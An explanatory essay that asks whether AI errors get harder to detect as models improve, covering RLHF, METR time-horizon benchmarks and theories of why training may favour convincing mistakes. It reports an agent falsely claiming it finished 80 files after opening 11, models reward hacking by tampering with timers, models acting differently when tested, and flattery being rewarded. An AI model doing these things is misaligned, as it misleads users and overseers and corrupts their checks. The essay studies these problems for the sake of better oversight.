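# Rapid improvement in generative AI and whether its errors become harder to detect

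## What is claimed, and what "harder to detect" means

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or sound on request. Its best-known form is the large language model, which powers chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. These systems have improved quickly since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but they still make mistakes. Some researchers think the remaining mistakes are becoming harder to spot, so that people and automatic tests catch a smaller share of them.

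Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, gave an early and clear version of this idea. She told the Associated Press reporter Matt O'Brien for *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…* (2023) that developers might tune language models to be right more often, but that the models would still fail, probably in cases where it is "harder for a person reading the text to notice, because they are more obscure". She offered no measurements to support this prediction. Eleven months later, OpenAI made much the same point about its own product in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), writing that "ChatGPT becomes more accurate and its mistakes become more subtle", which makes the job harder for the people it pays to rate answers.

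The worry has persisted even though AI has improved considerably. Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Scaled Cognition, told Axios that a fall in hallucinations (false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact) does not comfort him (*AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*, 2026). He compared it to hearing that most of an iceberg is under water, which he said makes nobody feel better.

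### How developers train and test a language model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers to calculate, for a given text, the probability of each possible next word. During training, software goes through an enormous quantity of writing and adjusts the numbers to make the word that actually came next more likely. To produce an answer, the model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Nothing in this procedure tests whether a sentence is true. Bender concluded that such models always make things up and are right by chance, but her prediction about obscure errors does not depend on that stronger view.

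Developers then refine the model in a stage called post-training. A growing part of the effort to improve models now goes into this stage, heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*. One important method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. A rater compares several answers to the same request and marks the best one.

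RLHF therefore works only as well as its raters do. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) that AI "critic" models could point out hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless". When a rater misses an error, the user may get a wrong answer, and the training process may reward the model for giving it.

Developers compare one model with the next using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark might be a few hundred mathematics problems with known solutions, or a collection of software bugs with tests that a correct repair must pass. The scoring itself can be wrong. Stanford researchers who examined thousands of benchmarks think about 5% could have serious flaws, according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025).

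### The four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The capability of AI systems is rising fast.
2. Errors persist as capability rises.
3. The errors that remain are harder to detect.
4. Checking does not improve fast enough to make up for this.

Capability means what a system can do at its best or on average, and researchers usually measure it by success on a set of tasks. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the length of task a model can complete had doubled about every 196 days over its full series of models. Progress may since have sped up. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated in a November 2026 report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The technology writer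 Ramez Naam disputes this whole picture in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from real work inside OpenAI and Google show far less ability than the benchmark trends imply. Even if he is right, hidden errors remain a concern, because the concern depends on models improving but not at any particular rate. Speed matters mainly because faster improvement gives checkers less time to adapt.

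The premise that errors persist seems the safest, but it does not require the *same* failure modes (recognisable ways of going wrong, such as inventing a source) to persist. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 published findings about language models, many of them failings, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They classified 44% of the findings as expired, 34% as weakened, 16% as persisting and 6% as stronger. So old failings often do go away. But researchers can only publish a failing that somebody has noticed, so retesting published findings is a poor way to discover whether less noticeable failings have replaced the old ones.

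Some current errors are hard to notice because the output looks complete. Fortune (2026) described a user who asked Claude to go through 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude's final report listed all 80 files as done, but the user looked more closely and found that it had opened only 11. In a chat window, a person can correct errors as they appear, but an agent, an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on its own, may run for hours before anyone looks.

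It is fairly well established that good presentation can hide errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent language and the style of citations strongly shape how people evaluate a model's output, and can mask factual mistakes. This does not establish the third premise, that the masking gets worse from one generation of models to the next.

Catching an error also depends on what the checker already knows. When John Schulman of OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT to MIT Technology Review (2022), it misdescribed the design of DALL-E, the company's image generator. He could correct it because he already knew the design, and ChatGPT then gave a correct answer. Institutions have a related difficulty. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out that people spent centuries building checks against human error, such as double-entry bookkeeping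 and counting surgical instruments after an operation. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge and to admit some ignorance when they do. Schneier and Sanders argue that models make mistakes almost anywhere and in the same confident tone, so a reviewer who checks only the hard parts will miss some.

### A better tool, and the optimist's reply

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that better capability "does not automatically improve reliability". Reliability is how consistently and predictably a system performs, including across repeated runs and reworded requests. For example, two agents might each complete half of 100 tasks. One completes the same 50 every time, while the other completes any given task on about half of its attempts. A benchmark that reports average success gives both a score of 50%, but a user can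 learn which tasks to give the first agent but not the second.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Among other things, they measured whether an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success. When it does, a reviewer with limited time knows which outputs to check first. Professor Chen of CUHK Business School similarly warns firms not to assume that a more advanced or expensive model will make better operational decisions. He adds that biases change as model designs change, so a checker who has learned to look for the old ones may miss the new ones.

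None of this shows that the remaining errors are harder to catch, because an agent can be very unreliable and still fail in ways anyone would notice.

Optimists can reasonably reply that even if errors are getting subtler, fewer errors and better checkers may more than make up for it. In June 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that hallucinations would be in a "much, much better place" within a year and a half or two, and that people would no longer talk about them by then, as O'Brien reported. People still talk about them, but there is some support for his prediction of improvement. The press release for this year's International AI Safety Report, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, lists hallucinations among the failures that have become less common. Checkers also have new tools. OpenAI found that reviewers of ChatGPT's code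 who had help from an AI critic outperformed unaided reviewers 60% of the time, although it conceded that on an extremely complex task even an expert with such help may not be able to judge the answer.

### Counting the errors that slip through

Whether the optimist is right is partly a matter of arithmetic. A checker is a person or AI system that judges whether an output is right. The error rate, *e*, is the share of outputs that are wrong. The miss rate, *m*, is the share of wrong outputs that the checker accepts as right. With *N* outputs in total, the number of undetected errors, *U*, is

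U = N × e × m

In this invented example, the newer model makes far fewer errors, but the checker misses three times as large a share of them.

| | Outputs (N) | Error rate (e) | Miss rate (m) | Errors made | Errors caught | Undetected errors (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1,000 | 20% | 20% | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Newer model | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Newer model, used three times as much | 3,000 | 5% | 60% | 150 | 60 | 90 |

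Although the newer model's errors are much harder to detect, the chance that an output contains an error that gets past the checker drops from 4% to 3%. Heavier use can still bring the total number of undetected errors back up. In this example, the total returns to 40 if volume grows by a third and reaches 90 if volume triples.

Subtler errors can raise the miss rate only as far as 100%. If the newer model's error rate were below 4%, each output would be safer than the older model's even if the checker caught nothing. The miss rate has little room to rise when the checker already misses most errors.

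A user who counts only the errors they catch will see a fall from 160 to 20 between the two models, an eightfold improvement. But the true error rate has fallen fourfold, and the number of undetected errors has fallen by a quarter. When errors get harder to detect, everyday use makes the tool seem better than it is.

Invented references in scientific papers are a real but messy example of how greater volume can mean more errors even when models make them less often. A 2023 study found that 55% of ChatGPT's citations were fake. When Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, the models rarely made any up. Yet Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 invented citations. A separate audit, described in Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026), found suspect references in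 6.3 of every 10,000 papers in 2023 and in 23 of every 10,000 in early 2026. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led that audit, thinks wider use of language models, including older ones, probably explains the increase, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*. The audit cannot prove that AI produced all the suspect references.

Invented citations are among the easiest errors to check, because anyone can look them up. Yin found that preprint moderators and journals still stop only a fraction of them, so a high miss rate may simply mean that nobody checked.

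### Three things "harder to detect" can mean

An interview about speech technology in Inside Science contrasts two sorts of mistake. Sometimes a transcript goes completely off the rails and the reader can tell from the funny sequence of words. Sometimes it loses a "not", and the sentence reads perfectly well while meaning the opposite. (The automatic transcript of the interview itself turned "negation" into "litigation".)

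Suppose the older model makes 160 obvious errors, which the checker catches, and 40 subtle ones, which the checker misses. Developers then eliminate 140 of the obvious errors and 10 of the subtle ones, leaving 20 obvious and 30 subtle. The miss rate rises from 20% to 60%, although no individual error has become subtler. Bender's remark fits this reading well. The reading is also comparatively harmless, because if volume stays constant and checkers stay equally careful, removing errors cannot increase the number they miss.

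More troublingly, newer models may produce new subtle errors, or present the same false statement so convincingly that a checker who would once have caught it now accepts it. The number of undetected errors could then rise even without an increase in use.

"Harder" can also mean that finding errors takes more work. A reviewer who spends an hour on what used to take ten minutes may still miss the same share of errors, and a study that counts only missed errors would then show no change.

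### What kind of evidence bears on which premise

Benchmarks mainly measure capability. They can also measure error rates where there is a trustworthy answer key, and running the same test on successive models shows whether a known failure mode persists. They are much weaker evidence about how hard errors are to detect, because most benchmarks use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easily verified (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Checkers have the best chance of catching errors on such tasks.

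Measuring detection requires a different experiment, in which researchers know where the errors are and count how many reviewers miss. Ideally, the same people would review work from an older and a newer model, on the same tasks and with the same time allowed. To learn whether checking keeps up, researchers would give the same errors to unaided reviewers and to reviewers with better tools. Many studies make neither comparison. They show that people miss errors, often a lot of them, in the output of a single model, which cannot establish a trend.

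Only records from actual use provide data on the volume of errors, and they reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some problems may appear only in real-world use, and that systematic evaluations of agents' reliability are few and lack common standards. The report's press release adds that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit. But records from use contain only the errors that someone eventually found, so they give at best a lower bound on the number of undetected errors.

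Complaints are a poor guide even to the error rate. Rzeczpospolita's *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* describes an analysis of more than 1.2 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The share of "both are bad" votes for the same pairs of models rose by 1.71 percentage points every month, although the models had not changed.

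## Benchmark evidence for exponential improvement

On 20 November 2026, METR updated the chart of AI time horizons that people most often cite as evidence of exponential progress in AI. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon of the best models now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. At that doubling rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year.

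The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks than METR used before, as well as more open-ended tasks, on which the models did less well. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

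Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, plausibly explains this split. It has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check a solution automatically. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. The fastest measured progress is therefore on work where errors are easiest to catch, and the same charts are much weaker evidence about work that needs a human judge.

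### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Time Horizon 1.1, the version it used from January 2026, has 228 tasks. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

METR then pays people to do the tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. METR defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. When METR has no reliable human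 time for a task, its researchers estimate one.

Next, an AI model attempts each task several times, using software that lets it run commands and use other tools. Each attempt either passes or fails. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. In a slightly simplified notation, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* describes how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. METR's software calculates the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is exactly one half, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon.

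For a hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a *β* of 1, the formula predicts success on 80% of attempts at a 15-minute task, 50% at a one-hour task and 20% at a four-hour task. METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter than the 50% ones but have grown at a similar pace.

METR estimates a range of uncertainty by repeating the calculation many times on random resamples of its tasks and the model's attempts. It also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variations on one puzzle do not count as twenty independent pieces of evidence.

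A model's "time horizon" is how long a person takes on tasks that the model completes about half the time. Many people mistake it for how long an AI can work unsupervised, but an AI usually finishes a task several times faster than a person does. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do half of everything a person does in two hours. Even on METR's own tasks, the 50% is an average, and success can vary widely from task to task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and gave mixed results on the rest.

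### From three and a half minutes to a working week

This table shows METR's Time Horizon 1.1 estimates for some leading models. The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from METR (January 2026), and those for Claude Opus 4.6 are from Lee.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
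| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon grew about ninetyfold in 32 months. Errors in the individual figures could not plausibly explain all of that growth, since even the bottom of the interval for Opus 4.5 is about 25 times the top of the interval for GPT-4. The exact rate of growth is less certain.

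METR's estimate of the rate depends on which models and tasks it includes. The doubling time is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates for the same models changed, falling for GPT-4 and rising by 55% for GPT-5. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, but it considers the new suite better overall.

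The 3.6 months in the November report is about 110 days, slower than the 89 days METR gave in January for models since 2024. But METR has again changed its tasks, so I would not read much into the difference.

Forecasters have tended to guess too low. In early 2026, *i underestimated ai capabilities again* predicted that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of around 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours. If GPT-6 Astra's "working week" means 40 hours, the longest horizon has already reached that 80th percentile.

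### How much depends on METR's choices

In March 2026 METR reported a mistake in the fitting procedure behind these estimates, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve slightly too flat. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction came after the January figures in the table above but before the figure for Opus 4.6.

The same post examines other choices METR could reasonably have made. One problem comes from very easy tasks. A logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a task that takes a person a few seconds, but models occasionally do. Fitting these failures flattens the whole curve, which moves a strong model's 50% point to longer tasks. METR tested the effect by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the assumed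 results were better than the real ones.

Other reasonable curves lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons, in some cases to double. The version that best predicted results on unseen families of tasks used the same steepness for every model, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate steepness for each one.

Human times are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its paid workers fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where researchers estimated the length instead, 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four. This noise matters most for long tasks, because METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The tasks that appear longest are likely to be ones whose length METR overestimated, which makes the best models look better than they are. Correcting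 for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

A few public tasks may also distort the result. About 15% of the suite is public. Leaving those tasks out usually changes a model's 50% horizon by 5 to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is simply good at this type of task, and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate.

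METR considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these modelling choices, often a factor of two in either direction. Exponential growth makes errors of this size less important than they look. If horizons double every 3.6 months and METR's figure for a model is twice what it should be, the true horizon reaches that figure 3.6 months later. A 35% overestimate, which the choice of curve can cause, moves the date by about two months. These errors would mislead us about the trend only if they grew from one model to the next. Some of them probably do, because most affect the strongest models most. I think the case for rapid growth still holds, but the case for recent *acceleration* in METR's older data is fairly weak. Lee reached a similar view in April, writing that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

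In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He points out that the tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or costly mistakes, and that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample. METR accepts much of the criticism about realism. It notes that its paid workers know less about a project than the people who normally do such work, so its two-hour tasks are best compared with two hours of work by a new hire.

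The criticism of the sample casts more doubt on the length of the horizons than on their growth rate. If METR's workers took twice as long as typical experts on every task, all the horizons would be double what they should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. The criticism that the tasks are unrealistic is harder to answer, because progress on tidy tasks may not carry over to messy ones at the same rate. Naam argues that the gap between benchmark forecasts and real work is widening. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that take two to four hours, which is much shorter than a working week.

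### Exponential or S-shaped?

Nothing grows exponentially forever, so some people ask whether growth has already begun to slow. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then slows after an inflection point and levels off. In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid to METR's data and found that its inflection point had already passed.

Later measurements allow a rough test of this. An ordinary logistic curve reaches half its final height at the inflection point. GPT-5.2, the leading model before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about six hours. If horizons followed a logistic curve that had already passed its inflection, six hours was more than half the ceiling, and no model should get beyond about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours that same month. The interval around that estimate is wide, so the result alone proves little, but a working week is more than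 three times the supposed ceiling.

If a sigmoid instead describes the *logarithm* of the horizon, growth would continue past 12 hours, but each doubling would take longer than the last. The available doubling times don't show whether this is happening, because METR has changed its tasks between estimates. So the later evidence counts strongly against a ceiling close to the early 2026 level, but it doesn't rule out a gentle slowdown.

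METR rejects a logistic trend for a more general reason. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR says it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and for models released up to March 2025 it found that an exponential fitted much better than either a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, which rises ever more steeply. This is a good reason to distrust any particular estimate of the ceiling, but it doesn't show that there is no ceiling.

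A better argument for a slowdown is based on what caused the recent speed. *metr time horizons now 10x year* predicts that the fast pace since 2024 will probably give way to a slower one in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. A company can easily increase a small budget item tenfold, but an item that already takes up much of the budget can grow only about as fast as the budget itself. The doubling time reported in November was 3.6 months, which shows no return to the old seven months, but the predicted slowdown could still come by the end of 2027.

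### A second measure: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It therefore depends less than METR's chart on any one set of tasks, although it still reflects whatever the benchmarks have in common.

Epoch estimates that the best models have improved by 14 points a year on its index since late 2024. OpenAI measured 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The two figures cover different periods and may use different tests, so the gap is weak evidence of acceleration. Both show progress continuing at a good pace.

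A constant yearly gain in ECI points plots as a straight line, but it could still represent exponential growth, depending on what a point means. If each extra point corresponded to a 15% longer time horizon, 14 points would multiply the horizon by about seven, and a steady rise in the index would mean exponential growth in horizons. If each point corresponded to an extra ten minutes instead, the same rise would mean linear growth. The ECI can therefore show that models keep getting better on many tests, and it can show a change of pace, but by itself it cannot show that anything is doubling. Some forecasters use ECI scores to extend METR's trend to longer horizons, and Naam criticizes these forecasts too.

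### Has progress at Anthropic doubled its speed?

The strongest claim of acceleration concerns a single company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees. They estimate that progress there has roughly doubled in speed, based partly on the benchmark index that Anthropic itself uses. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Infobae reported.

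Zvi thinks the unreleased models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. He acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would fit that explanation. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next generation.) The unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the technical document that Anthropic published with an earlier model.

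A jump may still be part of the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also matched the data quite well. This is one person's informal reading of a graph with few points. The difference matters because a jump puts a company ahead once, whereas a steeper slope puts it further ahead every month. dprkay's version includes both, so it still shows acceleration, but less than a version without the jump would.

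METR cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. It also noted that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look fast by comparison.

The dispute over the cause is harder for outsiders to judge. METR estimates that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considers this number very uncertain. The obvious alternative is that Anthropic is spending more on computing power, which can improve models without any help from AI, but METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but METR thinks none of these could explain why it has lasted.

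The two explanations also overlap, because AI assistance costs money. At list prices, the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, 62% more than in September. If something similar is happening at Anthropic, some of the progress that comes from using AI also comes from spending more. METR's finding about training compute doesn't by itself separate the two.

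Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers. In a statement reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to fit it together. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much" and notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access.

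In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence of acceleration, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

I find the 1.9 fairly credible as a description of Anthropic's test scores, but much less reliable as a measure of how quickly AI is getting better at everything. The 80% is an informed opinion, and outsiders mostly can't see what it is based on.

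### The measurement ceiling

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if it has tasks that the model fails. As models improve, METR runs out of such tasks. None of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 is longer than 30 hours, yet the interval for Opus 4.6 extends to 66 hours. The top of that range is an extrapolation beyond METR's data.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. The longer tasks in the November update raise this limit, but paying several professionals to spend a week or more on each of dozens of tasks makes the method more expensive. METR could not obtain human times even for most of its eight-hour tasks.

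Models sometimes make the problem worse by reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For instance, a model that has to make a program faster might tamper with the timer. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts. Several people then review the flagged attempts and decide whether to change the scores.

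There is no neutral way to score an attempt in which the model cheated. Counting it as a failure may underestimate a model that could have done the task without cheating, but counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The choice makes little difference for most models, but METR's estimate of the 50% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating.

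The highest of these figures is more than 23 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. A scoring decision can thus make the same model look like a disappointment or a huge leap. The two higher figures are also far above 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable.

METR could calculate these alternatives only because it noticed the cheating. If a model cheats and nobody notices, the attempt counts as an ordinary success. Measured horizons would therefore rise if models got better at hiding their cheating, even if they became no more capable. I know of no evidence that this explains much of the trend, and several layers of review make a large effect less likely. But the trend depends on METR's ability to catch bad work, and we can't tell from a rising horizon whether that ability is keeping up.

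### Why a capability trend says little about subtlety

Even if the exponential trend is real, that does not mean errors are becoming harder to detect, let alone exponentially harder.

Under METR's formula, a model with a *β* of 1 has a predicted failure rate on a one-hour task of 50% when its horizon is one hour, 33% when it is two hours, 20% when it is four and about 8% when it is twelve. People who keep giving AI the same work should therefore see fewer failures as the horizon grows, but people who give each new model longer tasks may not. By definition, a model fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, whether that is four minutes or forty hours, so the error rate doesn't fall if users lengthen their tasks as fast as the horizon grows.

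The formula, however, does not include the miss rate. Suppose two models fail exactly the same tasks, but one stops with an error message each time and the other produces a neat program that gives wrong answers on leap days. METR would assign both the same time horizon, although a busy user would notice every failure of the first model and perhaps few of the second's. The ECI and the index behind the Anthropic finding have the same limitation, because benchmark scores measure how well a model did, not how easily a person could have spotted its mistakes.

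For this reason, nobody can use a doubling time for capability to calculate whether, or how quickly, errors are becoming harder to detect. A model whose horizon has doubled might make errors that are harder to catch, easier to catch or no different. None of the series described here measures which of these is happening.

In follow-up work, METR found that the performance of AI agents "drops substantially" when people judge their output as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. Some output passes the tests even though a careful reviewer would reject it, and these missed errors can be counted.

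Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, the tests pass 60 of them, and a reviewer rejects 20 of those 60. If the 40 that failed the tests really were bad, the agent made 60 errors and the tests missed 20, a miss rate of one third. If researchers repeated this with each new generation of models, using the same kinds of task and equally careful reviewers, they could measure how the miss rate of automatic tests changes over time. They would still not be counting the errors that the reviewers themselves overlook.

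## Theoretical reasons why remaining errors may be harder to catch

Capability trends cannot show whether a model's mistakes are getting harder to catch, so people who expect this rely largely on theory. They argue that developers mostly fix the errors they notice, that training can reward convincing mistakes, that people stop checking carefully once errors are rare, and that AI will produce work too difficult and too plentiful for people to review. None of these arguments depends on AI systems intending to deceive anyone.

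### Developers fix the errors they notice

Suppose a model makes 120 errors on a fixed set of tasks. A checker catches 90% of the 100 obvious errors and 30% of the 20 subtle ones. Developers then fix every error the checker caught and run the same tasks again.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 100 | 20 | 96 | 24 | 80% |
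| After one round of fixes | 10 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 55% |
| After two rounds | 1 | 10 | 4 | 7 | 36% |

(The last two rows contain rounded figures.)

The share of errors caught falls in each round, although no individual error has become subtler. If the rounds continued, the share would approach 30%, the catch rate for subtle errors. The number of undetected errors also falls, from 24 to about 11 and then to 7.

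This calculation assumes that the checker has a fresh chance of catching an error they missed before. That is plausible if they missed it because they were tired or in a hurry, but they will probably miss it again if they don't know the subject. In the extreme case, the checker catches none of the 24 remaining errors, so the catch rate drops from 80% to zero and the fixes don't reduce the number of undetected errors. Real checkers are presumably somewhere in between.

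The argument also assumes that developers improve a model by fixing errors they have seen, but many improvements don't work this way. A model that learns more chemistry from better training data may stop making subtle chemistry mistakes that nobody had found. If an improvement removed 80% of both types of error, 20 obvious and 4 subtle ones would remain, and the checker would still catch 80% of them. Developers can also find errors that users can't, because they have answer keys, paid experts and AI critics. Selection should therefore matter most when developers rely on users' complaints, or on the same quick impressions that users form.

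### Training on a checker's approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback can make mistakes more convincing, which selection alone cannot do. Suppose a rater approves every correct answer, along with any wrong answer whose error they miss. In terms of the error rate *e* and the miss rate *m*, the share of answers the rater approves is

A = 1 − e × (1 − m)

The last part of the formula, e × (1 − m), is the share of answers that are wrong and that the rater catches. Training that maximises approval therefore minimises *caught* errors. It can do this by making the model right more often or by making its mistakes more convincing.

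For example, if 20% of a model's answers are wrong and the rater misses 20% of those errors, the rater approves 84% of answers. Halving the error rate to 10% raises approval to 92%, and so does raising the miss rate to 60% with the error rate unchanged. The model earns the same reward either way, but undetected errors fall from 4% of answers to 2% in the first case and rise to 12% in the second.

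Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that institutions learning from their mistakes can respond only to the errors they observe, which may be a small part of the total.

The formula doesn't determine which way training will go. On questions the model can learn to answer, being right is probably the most dependable way to win approval. On questions beyond its ability, the model can't become more accurate, but it can still learn to sound confident and give an impressive list of citations. Such features sway users, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that users also prefer models that flatter them. Raters with the same tendencies would reward confidence, citations and flattery.

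A more accurate reward can remove the effect. If the reward depends only on whether an answer is right, the formula becomes A = 1 − e, and a convincing mistake gets the same reward as an obvious one. Partial verification also helps. Suppose the developer verifies a random half of the answers and bases the reward for the other half on the rater's approval. The starting reward is then 82%. Halving the error rate raises it to 91%, but making mistakes more convincing, as before, raises it only to 86%.

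However, the reward must penalize the errors that fool users. If software tests never include a leap day, a program that fails only on leap days still earns full reward, even if the tests are objective. Expert raters would catch more errors than ordinary raters, but most users would probably miss the errors that experts missed. Better raters could therefore reduce the number of errors while raising the share of remaining errors that users miss. A reward for right answers can also encourage a model to guess when it is unsure.

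Theory shows that this pressure exists whenever raters miss errors, but only experiments can show how strong it is.

### The price of looking for rare errors

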